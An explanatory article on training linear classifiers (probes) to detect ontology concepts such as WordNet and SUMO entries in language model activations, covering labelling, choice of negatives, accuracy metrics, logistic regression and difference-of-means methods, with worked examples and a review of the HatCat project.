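# Linear classifiers for ontology concepts in model activations: training, accuracy, concept specificity and data quality

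## What a concept classifier is

A concept classifier is a small statistical model that takes a neural network's internal state as input and predicts whether one named concept, such as *dog*, is present in the text or image the network is processing. Researchers usually call it a probe. They train it on examples with and without the concept, without changing the network itself. Probes are a tool of interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. They belong to what *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) calls the concept-based approach, in which researchers start with a set of human concepts and look inside the network for something that corresponds to each.

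The concepts can come from an ontology, which is a structured list of concepts and the relations between them, chiefly "is a kind of". Large ontologies have tens of thousands of entries. A researcher who trains one classifier per entry gets thousands of detectors, for concepts as broad as *organism* and as narrow as *poodle*.

### From text to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. At this stage "bark" has the same vector in a sentence about an oak as in a sentence about a dog. Each layer of the model then recomputes the vectors using information from the preceding tokens, so the two "barks" have different vectors in later layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers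 and 4,096 numbers in each vector, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers.

A classifier needs one vector per example, so researchers must choose how to get it from the activations of many tokens. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested two options on texts of one to three sentences. One was the activation of the last token, which can carry information about everything before it, and the other was the average over all tokens at a layer. The average gave better accuracy at most layers. It failed on longer texts, because a concept that appears in only two of a story's 32 sentences has very little effect on the average over the whole story. When the concept belongs to a particular word, researchers can use the activation at that word instead, as *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) does to study base forms and inflections.

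The classifier uses all 4,096 numbers because a concept like *dog* is more likely to show up as a pattern across many of them than in a single one. According to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers who tried to interpret single neurons (the individual positions in the vector) found that one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated kinds of feature. A linear classifier is about the simplest device that can detect a pattern across many positions.

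### The weighted sum and the threshold

The classifier has one weight for each number in the activation, plus one constant, the bias. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the activation, w₁ to w_d are the weights, b is the bias and d is the length of the vector. For example, if d = 3, the weights are (0.8, 0.3, −1.2) and the bias is −0.2, an input with the activation (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) gets the score 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.5. Another with the activation (0.5, 1.0, 1.5) gets 0.4 + 0.3 − 1.8 − 0.2 = −1.3.

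A score can be any number, so the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), is often used to convert it to a value between 0 and 1. For the two toy inputs, this gives about 0.62 and 0.21. With a threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to a score of zero, the classifier outputs "present" for the first input and "absent" for the second. The threshold can be changed without retraining. Raising it to 0.9, for example, would reduce false alarms but miss more dogs.

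Geometrically, each activation is a point in a space with d dimensions. The points with a score of exactly zero form a flat boundary, called a hyperplane, with "present" on one side and "absent" on the other. The weight vector is perpendicular to this boundary. Training means finding weights that put as many examples as possible on the correct side. The classifier is called linear because the boundary is flat. If no flat boundary separates the examples of a concept from everything else, no choice of weights will classify every example correctly.

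Abdelwahab and colleagues trained a classifier for *ambition* on Llama-3-8B and applied it word by word to stories that each have only two sentences involving ambition. Averaged over 50 stories, the output rises above 0.5 in those sentences and falls back below it afterwards. The classifier adds almost no computation to running the model, so the group proposes running many of them at once as monitors.

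### Ontologies: WordNet and SUMO

WordNet is a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of synonyms that share one meaning, usually with a short definition called a gloss. *WordNet* (Miller, 1995) reported that the database had more than 118,000 word forms and 90,000 senses, and that about 17% of the words had more than one sense.

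The word *dog* has several senses. ConceptNet, a public graph of word meanings that incorporates WordNet, has an *en dog (n)* page whose synonyms include "domestic dog", "andiron" (a metal support for logs in a fireplace), "pawl" (the catch in a ratchet), "frank" (the sausage) and "cad". Each of these belongs to a different synset. The distinction matters for training because the classifier's target is a sense rather than a string of letters, so a classifier for the animal should give a negative result on a sentence about hot dogs. WordNet users write the animal sense as dog.n.01, the first noun sense of "dog", and World of Taxonomy's *dog.n.01* entry defines it roughly as a domesticated member of the genus *Canis* that occurs in many breeds.

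The most important link between synsets here is hyponymy ("is a kind of"), whose inverse is hypernymy. Miller gives the chain sugar maple, maple, tree, plant. Hyponymy is transitive, so a sugar maple is a kind of tree even though no direct link joins the two. Most noun synsets have a single parent, so the nouns form a roughly tree-shaped hierarchy with the broadest concepts at the top.

Miller called WordNet a lexical database. The Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO) is an ontology in the stricter sense. Its terms have a place in a hierarchy and also come with axioms, statements in formal logic that a program can draw conclusions from. Its maintainers count about 25,000 terms and 80,000 axioms, including those in the specialised ontologies for fields such as finance, law and medicine. They have also mapped SUMO to all of WordNet, which links its formal terms to ordinary English words.

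An axiom can combine the outputs of several classifiers to detect a concept that has no classifier of its own. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey, describes a method by Ribeiro and Leite with a rule that a long train which is also a freight train is a long freight train. If one classifier finds *long train* in the activations and another finds *freight train*, the rule implies *long freight train*, but errors in either classifier carry over to that result.

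### A small hierarchy

Five concepts will serve as the running example:

```
organism
└── animal
    └── dog
        ├── poodle
        └── beagle
```

*Organism*, *animal* and *dog* are ancestors of *poodle*, and *poodle* is their descendant. *Poodle* and *beagle* are siblings because they share the parent *dog*. Specificity is how narrow a concept is, and there are several ways to measure it. *Poodle* is the most specific concept on its branch and *organism* the least.

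The example simplifies WordNet's hierarchy, but this doesn't affect its logic. In WordNet, *dog* has two direct parents, *canine* and *domestic animal*. ConceptNet's *en beagle (n)* page lists *beagle* under *hound*, which makes it closer to a niece of *poodle* than a sister. ConceptNet's *en poodle (n, animal)* page also lists *large poodle* beneath *poodle*.

That logic determines how the labels for different concepts relate. A text about a poodle is a positive example for all four concepts on its branch. A text about a beagle is positive for *dog*, *animal* and *organism* but negative for *poodle*. A text about an oak is positive only for *organism*, and a text about a brick is negative for every concept in the diagram. The positives for *dog* are therefore a subset of the positives for *animal*. The higher the concept, the less its positives need to have in common, and the more abstract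 their shared features can be, as with a poodle, an oak and a bacterium compared with two poodles.

### Counting hits and misses

Suppose that a researcher runs a *dog* classifier on 100 texts, of which 20 contain a dog.

| | Output: dog | Output: no dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text contains a dog** | 16 true positives | 4 false negatives | 20 |
| **Text contains no dog** | 8 false positives | 72 true negatives | 80 |
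| **Total** | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of correct outputs, here (16 + 72)/100 = 88%. This is only 8 percentage points higher than the 80% that a classifier would reach on the same texts by always outputting "no dog".

Precision is the share of detections that are correct. The classifier output "dog" 24 times and was right 16 times, so its precision is 16/24, about 67%. Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier detected, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The useless classifier that never outputs "dog" has a recall of zero. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), which is 0.73 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so F1 is low for a classifier that flags everything (perfect recall, poor precision) or flags only the single most obvious dog (perfect precision, poor recall).

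All of these numbers depend on the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. The table gives only a range for the AUROC, because it records which side of the threshold each text fell on but not its score. The 20 positives and 80 negatives make 1,600 pairs. Every true positive outscores every true negative, so 16 × 72 = 1,152 pairs are in the right order. Every false negative scores below every false positive, so 4 × 8 = 32 pairs are in the wrong order. The other 416 could go either way, so the AUROC lies between 0.72 and 0.98.

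Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of inputs that contain the concept. If only one text in a hundred contained a dog, the same classifier would produce far more false alarms for each true detection, while its recall and AUROC could stay the same. Every cell of the table is also computed on the assumption that the labels are correct. If a text contains a dog but is labeled as not containing one, a correct detection is counted as a false positive.

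### From a few concepts to an ontology

According to the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), the method's first examples may date from 2015, when Köhn, and Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers on static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every context. The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), in which Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of several image networks and compared the classifiers to thermometers placed at different points. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into the classes of the ImageNet collection, their classifiers had an error rate of 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. The information about the class was already in the pixels, since a network cannot add any, and the layers rearranged it until a flat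 boundary could separate the classes. Alain and Bengio predicted the same classes that the network had learned to output, but they pointed out that a researcher could use any other labels.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained linear classifiers for concepts that the user chooses. To capture *striped*, a user collects photographs of striped things (30 in some of their experiments) and a set of random photographs, then trains a linear classifier to distinguish the network's activations on the two sets. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector. Kim and colleagues used it mainly to measure how strongly a network's output for *zebra* depends on stripes. They warned that any two sets of images, even random ones, will yield a vector, so they repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh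 random images, and kept only the concepts that gave consistent results. Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, had similar vectors. To separate such concepts, they trained one against the other, which in the running example would mean *poodle* against *beagle*.

Work on whole ontologies, rather than a handful of concepts, is more recent and still unfinished. *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models* (2021), an early attempt to find WordNet's structure in language models, reports that linear methods failed to recover it and concludes that the models do not encode meaning linearly. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) casts doubt on that conclusion, citing later work in which linear transformations of activations recover the distances between WordNet entries. Both findings concern relations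 between concepts, whereas a *dog* classifier has the easier task of separating texts with dogs from texts without them.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) trains one classifier for each of WordNet's broad categories, with the rest of the vocabulary as negatives. It trains them on the fixed vectors a model uses to score possible next tokens rather than on activations, so the classifiers don't take context into account. Abdelwahab and colleagues use activations and cover four concepts, with between 8,296 and 15,350 examples for each, leaving a larger set of concepts for future work.

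Scaling up to an ontology also adds a complication that four unrelated concepts do not have, because concepts in an ontology depend on one another. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) observes that studies typically train each classifier as though its concept were independent of the others. Every dog is an animal, but when the two classifiers are trained separately, the *dog* classifier can label a sentence positive while the *animal* classifier labels it negative.

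Anyone who wants to build classifiers on this scale most needs to know how accuracy changes with the specificity of the concept, from *organism* down to *poodle*, and with the training data, including the correctness of the labels and the number and variety of examples. The two effects are hard to separate in practice, because the ontology sets a concept's breadth and usually determines its positive and negative examples too.

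## Turning an ontology entry into labelled examples

An ontology entry contains little more than a name, a gloss and some links, but training a classifier takes hundreds or thousands of texts, each labelled "present" or "absent". How researchers turn the entry into labelled texts determines what the classifier detects. Sharkey and colleagues list the need for "carefully chosen data for well-defined concepts" in their review of the field's open problems.

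The work has six steps: writing a definition of what counts as an instance of the concept, gathering positive examples, choosing negative examples, labelling all the examples, checking the labels, and splitting the examples into training and test sets. Researchers go back and forth between these steps because labelling tends to reveal gaps in the definition.

### Deciding what counts

WordNet's gloss for the animal sense of *dog* describes an animal, but a labeller needs a rule for deciding whether a text contains the concept. The gloss doesn't specify whether to count "She has never owned a dog", "He was dog-tired", or a sentence that describes something barking and fetching the newspaper without using the word "dog". For a classifier meant to track what a model is processing, it makes sense to count the first sentence, because its topic is dogs even though there is no dog in it. It also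 makes sense to count the third and leave out the idiom. Someone who wants to search adverts for pets might decide otherwise. Either rule can work if the labeller applies it to every example in both the training and test sets.

Abdelwahab and colleagues found a way to identify such cases. They drafted a definition of each concept, then had GPT-4o write examples with and without the concept, leaving the draft definition out of the prompt. Each member of the group then relabelled the examples using both the draft and their own intuition. This exposed features they were relying on but had not written down. They added these to the definition and removed others that turned out not to matter. Two or three rounds were enough. Their final definition of *envy* is a person's resentment or discontent at an advantage that they lack and want and that someone else seems to have. Under this definition,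 a text about a runner who admires a rival's medal and is simply pleased for her is a negative example.

### Labels that follow from the hierarchy

Once a text has a label for one concept, the "is a kind of" links supply labels for others. "Present" carries over to every ancestor, as with the poodle text in the small hierarchy above. "Absent" carries over to every descendant, because a text with no animal in it can't have a dog or a poodle in it. Neither label carries over in the opposite direction, which leaves some gaps:

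| Text | organism | animal | dog | poodle | beagle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The poodle chased the beagle. | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The dog slept by the door. | yes | yes | yes | ? | ? |
| The cat slept by the door. | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| The oak lost a branch. | yes | no | no | no | no |
| The bridge rusted. | no | no | no | no | no |

Automatic labelling most easily goes wrong with texts like the one about the sleeping dog, which mentions no breed. A program that treats every text without the word "poodle" as a negative would use it as a negative for *poodle*, although the dog might be one. The researcher can leave such texts out, or define the concept so that only a stated or clearly implied poodle counts, in which case the question marks become "no". A program could also mislabel the sentence about the chase if it treated every text containing a beagle as a negative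 for *poodle*. No animal is both a purebred poodle and a purebred beagle, but a text can easily contain one of each.

The rule applies only to "is a kind of" links. A text about a tail isn't labelled *dog* just because a tail is part of a dog. The rule also carries over any awkward classifications in the ontology. WordNet places *dog* under both *canine* and *domestic animal*, so a text about a pack of feral dogs becomes a positive example of *domestic animal*.

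Negative examples are hard to find for *organism*, because people are organisms and nearly every novel, news report or email has a person in it. Concepts at the bottom of the hierarchy, such as *poodle*, appear in few texts, so positive examples are scarce instead.

### Three sources of examples

A sense-annotated corpus is a collection of ordinary texts in which people have marked words by hand with their dictionary senses. SemCor, a well-known example, consists of texts from the Brown Corpus of American English tagged with WordNet senses. To find positive examples for *dog*, a researcher can search for every word tagged with dog.n.01 or any of its descendants. This search excludes sentences about hot dogs, where "dog" has a different tag.

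Such corpora are small compared with the number of concepts, so a narrow concept like *poodle* may appear only a few times or never. The tags also apply to individual words rather than passages, so a paragraph entirely about a dog can have no dog tag if it always calls the dog "he". A missing tag is fair evidence that the text doesn't mention a dog only where the annotators tagged every noun, and in part of SemCor they tagged only the verbs.

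A researcher can use a language model to generate fifty sentences about poodles as easily as fifty about animals, and can set them in a kennel, a courtroom or a spaceship. The generated sentences resemble one another more than sentences by fifty different people would. A model asked for a sentence that doesn't involve ambition will also sometimes produce one that does, so somebody has to check the labels.

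Axioms can supply labels for complicated concepts once labels for simpler ones exist. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, trained small classifiers that map the internal state of an image network to concepts from an ontology. The rule about long freight trains comes from this line of work, and Leite (2022) gives more of the ontology, including these two axioms:

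```
WarTrain ⊒ ∃has.ReinforcedCar ⊓ ∃has.PassengerCar
TypeA    ≡ WarTrain ⊔ EmptyTrain
```

In words, any train with a reinforced car and a passenger car is a war train, and the trains of type A are exactly the war trains and the empty trains. If a dataset records which cars appear in each picture, a program can work out the other labels without manual labelling. For example, a picture with a reinforced car and a passenger car is positive for *WarTrain* and therefore for *TypeA*. The labels for different concepts can't contradict one another as long as the axioms are consistent.

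Negative examples depend on whether the axiom uses ≡, which works in both directions, or ⊒, which works in only one. The *WarTrain* axiom uses ⊒, so anything with the right cars is a war train, but something without them could be one too. Read strictly, the axiom yields positive examples of *WarTrain* but no negative ones. *TypeA* has the same gap, because ruling out type A requires ruling out a war train. To get negatives, the researcher has to assume that the listed condition is the only way to be a war train.

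In a related method, Massidda and Bacciu take images in which every pixel has a label, match the labels to concepts in an ontology, and use the matched labels to align directions in a network's activations with those concepts.

This method suits trains because their parts determine their type. It is much harder to list the parts that distinguish a dog from a wolf, and harder still to list the conditions that make a paragraph about a dog. For a concept like *dog*, the ontology mostly supplies links that carry labels from one concept to another, and someone still has to label examples of the most specific concepts. *On the Performance of Concept Probing* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite, 2025), a later paper from the train group, examines how training data affects classifiers of this kind.

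### Choosing negatives for *dog*

The same set of dog texts can produce quite different classifiers, depending on the negatives. A toy case with only two numbers per activation makes this visible. Suppose that the first number is high for texts about animals and the second is high for texts with words that often go with dogs, and that training places the boundary halfway between the positives and the nearest negatives. The table gives the scores from three classifiers, with a score above zero meaning "dog":

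| Text | Activation | Trained against the tax form: 2h₁ + h₂ − 2.5 | Trained against the wolf story: h₂ − 0.5 | Trained against all three: h₁ + 2h₂ − 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story about a dog | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Story about a wolf | (2, 0) | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Tax form | (0, 0) | −2.5 | −0.5 | −3 |
| Recipe for hot dogs | (0, 1) | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The tax form represents random negatives, which are texts drawn from a large collection without regard to their meaning. Most have nothing to do with animals, so a classifier trained with them gives its largest weight to the animal number. It is closer to an *animal* detector than a *dog* detector, so it flags the wolf. A test set with random negatives wouldn't reveal this, since the dog story and the tax form are far apart. Random negatives do cover a wide range of the texts the classifier will be used on, though a few will contain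 unlabelled mentions of dogs.

Wolves are siblings of dogs in WordNet, under the parent *canine*. A wolf story is a hard negative because it differs from the dog story in little besides the species. The animal number is the same for both stories, so the classifier ignores it and classifies the wolf story correctly. But it then scores the hot dog recipe as high as the dog story. A classifier trained only on dogs and wolves learns what separates the two, so it classifies other texts correctly only by chance.

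The toy case leaves out the problem that positive and negative examples can differ in more than the concept. If the dog texts come from a forum for pet owners and the negatives come from newspapers, a classifier can reach high accuracy by separating forum posts from news. A contrast pair such as "The dog barked at the postman" and "The child shouted at the postman" prevents this, because the two sentences have the same length, style and setting and differ only in the concept and what replaces it.

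The choice of replacement then matters. *making linear probes interpretable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses 64 pairs for a concept that covers AI and computers. One pair contrasts "Neural networks learn patterns from data" with "Students learn patterns from textbooks", and another contrasts language models that generate text with authors who write novels by hand. In both, people replace the machine, so a classifier that detects people and reverses the answer would do as well on these two pairs as one that detects AI. For *dog*, varying the replacement would help, with a child in one pair, a wolf in another and a car alarm in a third.

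A researcher can use all of these negatives together. In the last column of the table, one boundary classifies all four texts correctly, though real activations won't always allow this. The mix of negatives also affects what the test measures, because a classifier that gets 98% against tax forms may do far worse against wolves. A single accuracy figure for *dog* therefore means little unless the researcher states which negatives the test used.

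### Four concepts from start to finish

Abdelwahab and colleagues carried out every step for *ambition*, *investigation*, *democracy* and *envy*, using contrast pairs throughout. They split English books from Project Gutenberg, a free e-book library, into sentences and randomly selected passages of one to three consecutive sentences. They used GPT-4o to remove fragments, stray chapter numbers and passages that weren't mainly about people. This left 30,000 templates, which can be used for all the concepts because they aren't tied to any particular one.

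For each template, GPT-4o then wrote two new texts that imitated its sentence structure, one with the concept and one without. In one template, a Miss Anstice firmly announces that she wants the girls to understand something. In the positive example for *ambition*, Jake declares that he aims to reach a million followers this year. In the negative example, Sarah posts that she needs her followers to see something. The prompts specified a setting, such as sports, politics or social media, and the group changed it after every five examples for variety.

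The prompt for negatives asked for texts with no relevance to the concept, so a negative for *ambition* shouldn't depict laziness either. The pairs are therefore alike in form but were not designed to be close in meaning. A few are close anyway, such as a negative for *envy* in which the narrator admires a woman's profile picture and leaves her a heartfelt comment. A negative for *investigation* describes a man with ambition in his veins and would be a positive in the *ambition* dataset.

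All the templates are about people, which suits these four concepts. They would not work for *organism*, because both halves of nearly every pair would be positive.

The group didn't assume the generator had followed its instructions, so they had GPT-4o label every text in a second step, giving it the definition and asking for a 1 or a 0. They revised this second prompt until GPT-4o's labels matched more than 90% of their hand labels for each concept, with at least 360 hand labels per concept. The final agreement was 98% for *ambition*, 93% for *envy* and 92% for both *investigation* and *democracy*.

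These percentages aren't quite comparable. For *ambition* and *envy*, four people labelled 397 and 500 texts with substantial agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The group then dropped the texts that the four couldn't settle, leaving 360 and 471, so they didn't test the prompt on the hardest cases. A single person labelled 500 texts for *investigation* and 600 for *democracy*, so the group couldn't use disagreement to identify doubtful texts. All four percentages may also be somewhat too high, because the group measured the prompt on the texts they had used to improve it.

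They kept a pair only if its two halves received opposite labels. They also used word stems such as "ambit" and "aspir" to remove every pair that mentioned the concept or a close synonym, so that a classifier couldn't succeed by spotting the word "ambition". One of the stems for *envy* was "env". A program that looks for it at the start of any word would also remove unrelated texts that mention the environment or envelopes, which is harmless.

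Of the remaining examples, 70% went into a training set, 10% into a validation set for tuning and 20% into a test set. Keeping both halves of a pair in the same set is safest. If a pair is split between training and test, the classifier trains on the test example's sentence frame with the opposite label.

The group trained classifiers for seven open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families, with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. They fitted five classifiers with different random starting points at every layer and averaged the results. For Llama-3-8B, using the activation of the last token, the test accuracy was as follows:

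| Concept | Examples | Layer 1 | Layer 15 | Layer 32 | Layer 15, only 80 weights | Layer 32, only 80 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 11,854 | 81% | 91% | 92% | 80% | 88% |
| Investigation | 8,296 | 83% | 90% | 92% | 79% | 87% |
| Democracy | 10,270 | 79% | 96% | 95% | 80% | 92% |
| Envy | 15,350 | 84% | 95% | 94% | 87% | 87% |

Since every dataset is half positive and half negative, guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifiers scored about that before layer 1, where the last token's vector contains nothing about the words before it. Model size made little difference. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest of the seven models, reached 89% for *ambition* and 95% for *democracy* at layer 15.

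The last two columns come from a test of whether the classifiers read the concept from the activations or learn it from the training examples. A classifier with 4,096 weights has some capacity to learn the concept itself. Before training, the group therefore shrank each activation to as few as 20, 40 or 80 numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They conclude that a small classifier does nearly as well as a large one. This fits the last layer, where cutting the number of weights to 80 lowers accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points. It fits layer 15 less well, where accuracy falls by 8 to 16 points. At layer 1, the small classifier for *democracy* was more accurate than the full one, with 88% against 79%.

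They also trained classifiers on scrambled labels, and on activations from random input tokens. Accuracy on the real test set fell to about 50% in both cases, so the classifiers depend on a real link between activations and labels.

Before layer 1, the average activation over all tokens records only which words a text contains, without their order or context. A classifier for *ambition* trained on these averages reached 87% accuracy, so the remaining words usually reveal the label even after matching the sentence structure and deleting the obvious words. The pattern is similar on Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, which covers 500 concepts. Linear classifiers on activations have an average AUROC of 0.940 there, compared with 0.914 for a method that uses only the words in the text.

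Words like "aim" and "million followers" are good evidence of ambition, so the classifier may still be detecting ambition, but the test can't show whether it would work on a text that expresses ambition in unfamiliar words. The best layer for following a concept through the group's longer stories varied by concept. In Llama-3-8B it was layer 7 for *democracy* and layer 31 for *investigation*, so monitoring many concepts would probably require reading several layers.

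The group acknowledges that one model with one set of prompts wrote all the examples, so the training and test sets come from the same distribution and the measured accuracy may not hold for other text. Holding out a whole setting, such as training on everything except sports and then testing on sports, would be a somewhat stricter test. The group read samples to check whether the pairs followed their templates, but did not check systematically, and they accept that other patterns may still leak the label. Students rather than linguists did the hand labelling, and some of the texts were quite subjective, so the labels may contain an unknown number of errors. The group adds that part of the accuracy may still be due to the classifier itself, and that four concepts may not be representative of the rest.

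The amount of human work is the main obstacle to doing the same for an ontology. At 360 hand labels per concept, 7,000 concepts would need about 2.5 million labels, plus rounds of discussion over each definition.

### HatCat

HatCat, an open-source project by Possum Hodgkin, is an attempt to cover an ontology with much less work per concept. Its concept list, *sumo-wordnet-v4*, contains 7,269 concepts from SUMO with links to WordNet, arranged in five levels of 5, 56, 1,037, 2,069 and 4,102 concepts, from top to bottom. The list's description calls it the complete SUMO ontology, though it has less than a third of the roughly 25,000 terms that SUMO's maintainers count. The list also includes nine concepts that the HatCat team added, such as *SafetyMaskPersona* and *EmergentGodhead*. These terms have no dictionary definition or established usage, so a classifier for one of them can only be as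 clear as the team's definition.

The project has published 7,947 trained classifiers, which it calls lenses, under the name *lens-gemma-3-4b-first-light-v1*. They are based on a different concept list and read the activations of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Each classifier had 50 positive and 50 negative training examples, plus 20 of each for testing, which comes to 1.1 million texts in total if no two concepts share any. However, 100 training examples is very few for a single concept. The smallest of Abdelwahab and colleagues' datasets has about 5,800. With 40 test examples, one mistake changes the accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

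The number of examples is also the same at every level. Fifty texts might represent *poodle* reasonably well, but for *LivingThings*, at the top of the five-level list, the same number would have to cover everything from bacteria to whales. The top level also includes *PhysicalWorld*, and a proper negative for it would have to avoid matter, energy and physical phenomena. Carrying labels up from descendants could help, since the positives for thousands of narrow concepts would also be positives for the broad ones.

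Each of these classifiers is a small nonlinear neural network with three layers, trained on 100 examples. The full set takes up about 5.1 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which works out at around 320,000 weights per classifier. A linear classifier on the same activations would need a few thousand. Good results from HatCat would therefore not show that linear classifiers, which can't draw a curved boundary as these networks can, would cover the same concepts.

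According to HatCat's *The little model under the hat*, the project starts from the WordNet and SUMO entries and lets the model define each concept "in its own words", so nobody has to write thousands of definitions by hand. This has some merit if the aim is to find out what the model represents when it processes the word "poodle". But a wrong definition would produce wrong examples for both training and testing, so the classifier could pass its test and still miss what a person means by the concept.

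The project claims that its software monitors more than 8,000 concepts with a delay of under 25 milliseconds, uses less than 1 gigabyte of graphics memory and achieves "94% suppression". The suppression figure relates to steering, which means changing the model's activations to weaken a concept, and doesn't measure how well the classifiers detect one. The whole 5.1-gigabyte set can't fit in 1 gigabyte of memory, so the software presumably loads only part of it at a time. The description of the concept list also suggests this, as it mentions "hierarchical lens loading". The page for the trained classifiers gives no accuracy figures, either overall or by level.

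## Fitting a linear classifier to activations

Once the texts have labels, the researcher runs them through the network, collects the activations and looks for weights that separate the two groups. This requires choosing a layer, a way to get one vector from many tokens, a scale for the activations, a loss function, a penalty on large weights, and a threshold.

### Layer, token and scale

The usual way to choose a layer is to fit a classifier at every layer, compare the classifiers on the validation set and measure the best one once on the test set. Choosing the layer on the test set inflates the reported accuracy. For example, if the classifiers at all 32 layers of a model have a true accuracy of 80% and the test set has 40 examples, the size HatCat uses, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The best of the 32 would then score around 93% if their errors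 were independent. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller.

A milder form of the problem affects *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026), which reports linear classifiers for 28 emotion labels in seven models. Its layer choice was based on how well clusters of activations matched the labels rather than on classifier accuracy, but was still not fully separate from the held-out data. The paper therefore presents its accuracies as evidence that a linear classifier can recover the labels, not as unbiased estimates.

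For the step from many tokens to one vector, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares four options: the last token, the average, the maximum over tokens, and a weighted average that gives some tokens more influence than others. The average has a convenient property when the classifier is linear:

w · (h₁ + … + h_n)/n = (w · h₁ + … + w · h_n)/n

Here each h is the whole activation of one token, and w · h is the weighted sum of its numbers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines its linear classifier as the average of the token scores. Averaging the activations first and then scoring the average gives the same result, so a monitor can keep a running average as the text comes in. The order does matter for the maximum, which takes the largest value at each position of the vector, possibly from a different token each time, so the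 result may not resemble any activation the model computed. But the maximum doesn't dilute a single mention of a poodle in a long text, as the average did in Abdelwahab and colleagues' stories.

Some positions in an activation have much larger values than others, so researchers often subtract each position's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Without this step, a penalty on large weights falls more heavily on positions with small values, because a position with values around 0.01 needs a weight 100 times as large as one with values around 1 to have the same effect on the score. The means and standard deviations must come from the training set alone, and the classifier must apply the same ones to every later input.

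### Logistic regression and the penalty

Logistic regression is the standard way to find the weights. Let y_i be 1 if example i is positive and 0 if it is negative, and let p_i be the sigmoid of its score. The program looks for the weights and bias that minimise

J(w, b) = −(1/n) Σ [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)] + (λ/2)(w₁² + … + w_d²)

The sum measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. A positive example adds 0.11 to it if the output is 0.9 and 2.30 if the output is 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most. The last term is the L2 penalty, which grows with the squares of the weights, and λ sets its strength.

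No formula gives the minimum directly, so the program starts with small weights and improves them in steps of size η:

w ← w − η [(1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i) h_i + λw]

The step adds a little of a dog text's activation to the weights if the output for that text is too low, and subtracts a little of a tax form's activation if the output for the form is too high. The term λw also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which is why it is called "weight decay". The settings in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) are typical. Its classifiers for 12 broad WordNet noun categories, such as *person* and *artifact*, are trained with a step size of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.0001 and Adam, an algorithm that adapts the step for each weight.

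The best λ differs from concept to concept, so *Learning to Read Out* tries three values for each WordNet category. It splits the training data into three parts and checks each value on each part after fitting on the other two. It then refits with the best value on all the training data and uses the test data once. It also weights the examples so that a category's few members count as much in total as the many negatives. Without this weighting, a classifier for a narrow concept like *poodle* would have a very low loss if it always output "absent".

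Some researchers penalise the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, as *CFM* (2026) does in its image classifiers. This L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which suits *CFM* because each input number already corresponds to a concept and only a few should matter. It is less suitable for raw activations, where a concept is usually spread across many entries of the vector.

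### Difference of means, by hand

A much simpler method averages the activations of the positives (μ₊) and of the negatives (μ₋) and subtracts one from the other:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

Suppose there are two positives, (2, 1) and (3, 2), and two negatives, (0, 1) and (1, 0). Their means are (2.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and the difference between the means gives the weights, w = (2, 1). With these weights, the positives score 5 and 8, for an average of 6.5, and the negatives score 1 and 2, for an average of 1.5. The threshold is halfway between these averages, at 4. A new point, (2, 0.5), scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.5, which is above the threshold, so the classifier outputs "present".

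This method ignores how much the examples vary within each class. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for that:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies among examples with the same label and how the numbers vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept. In the four points above, both numbers vary equally within the classes and have no overall correlation, so LDA gives the same direction as the difference of means.

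Now suppose that with many more examples the means stay the same, but the estimated variance is 4 for the first number and 1 for the second, perhaps because the first number also depends on how formal the text is. The corrected weights are (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1), and the midpoint threshold is 1.75. The new point scores 1.5, so the output changes to "absent".

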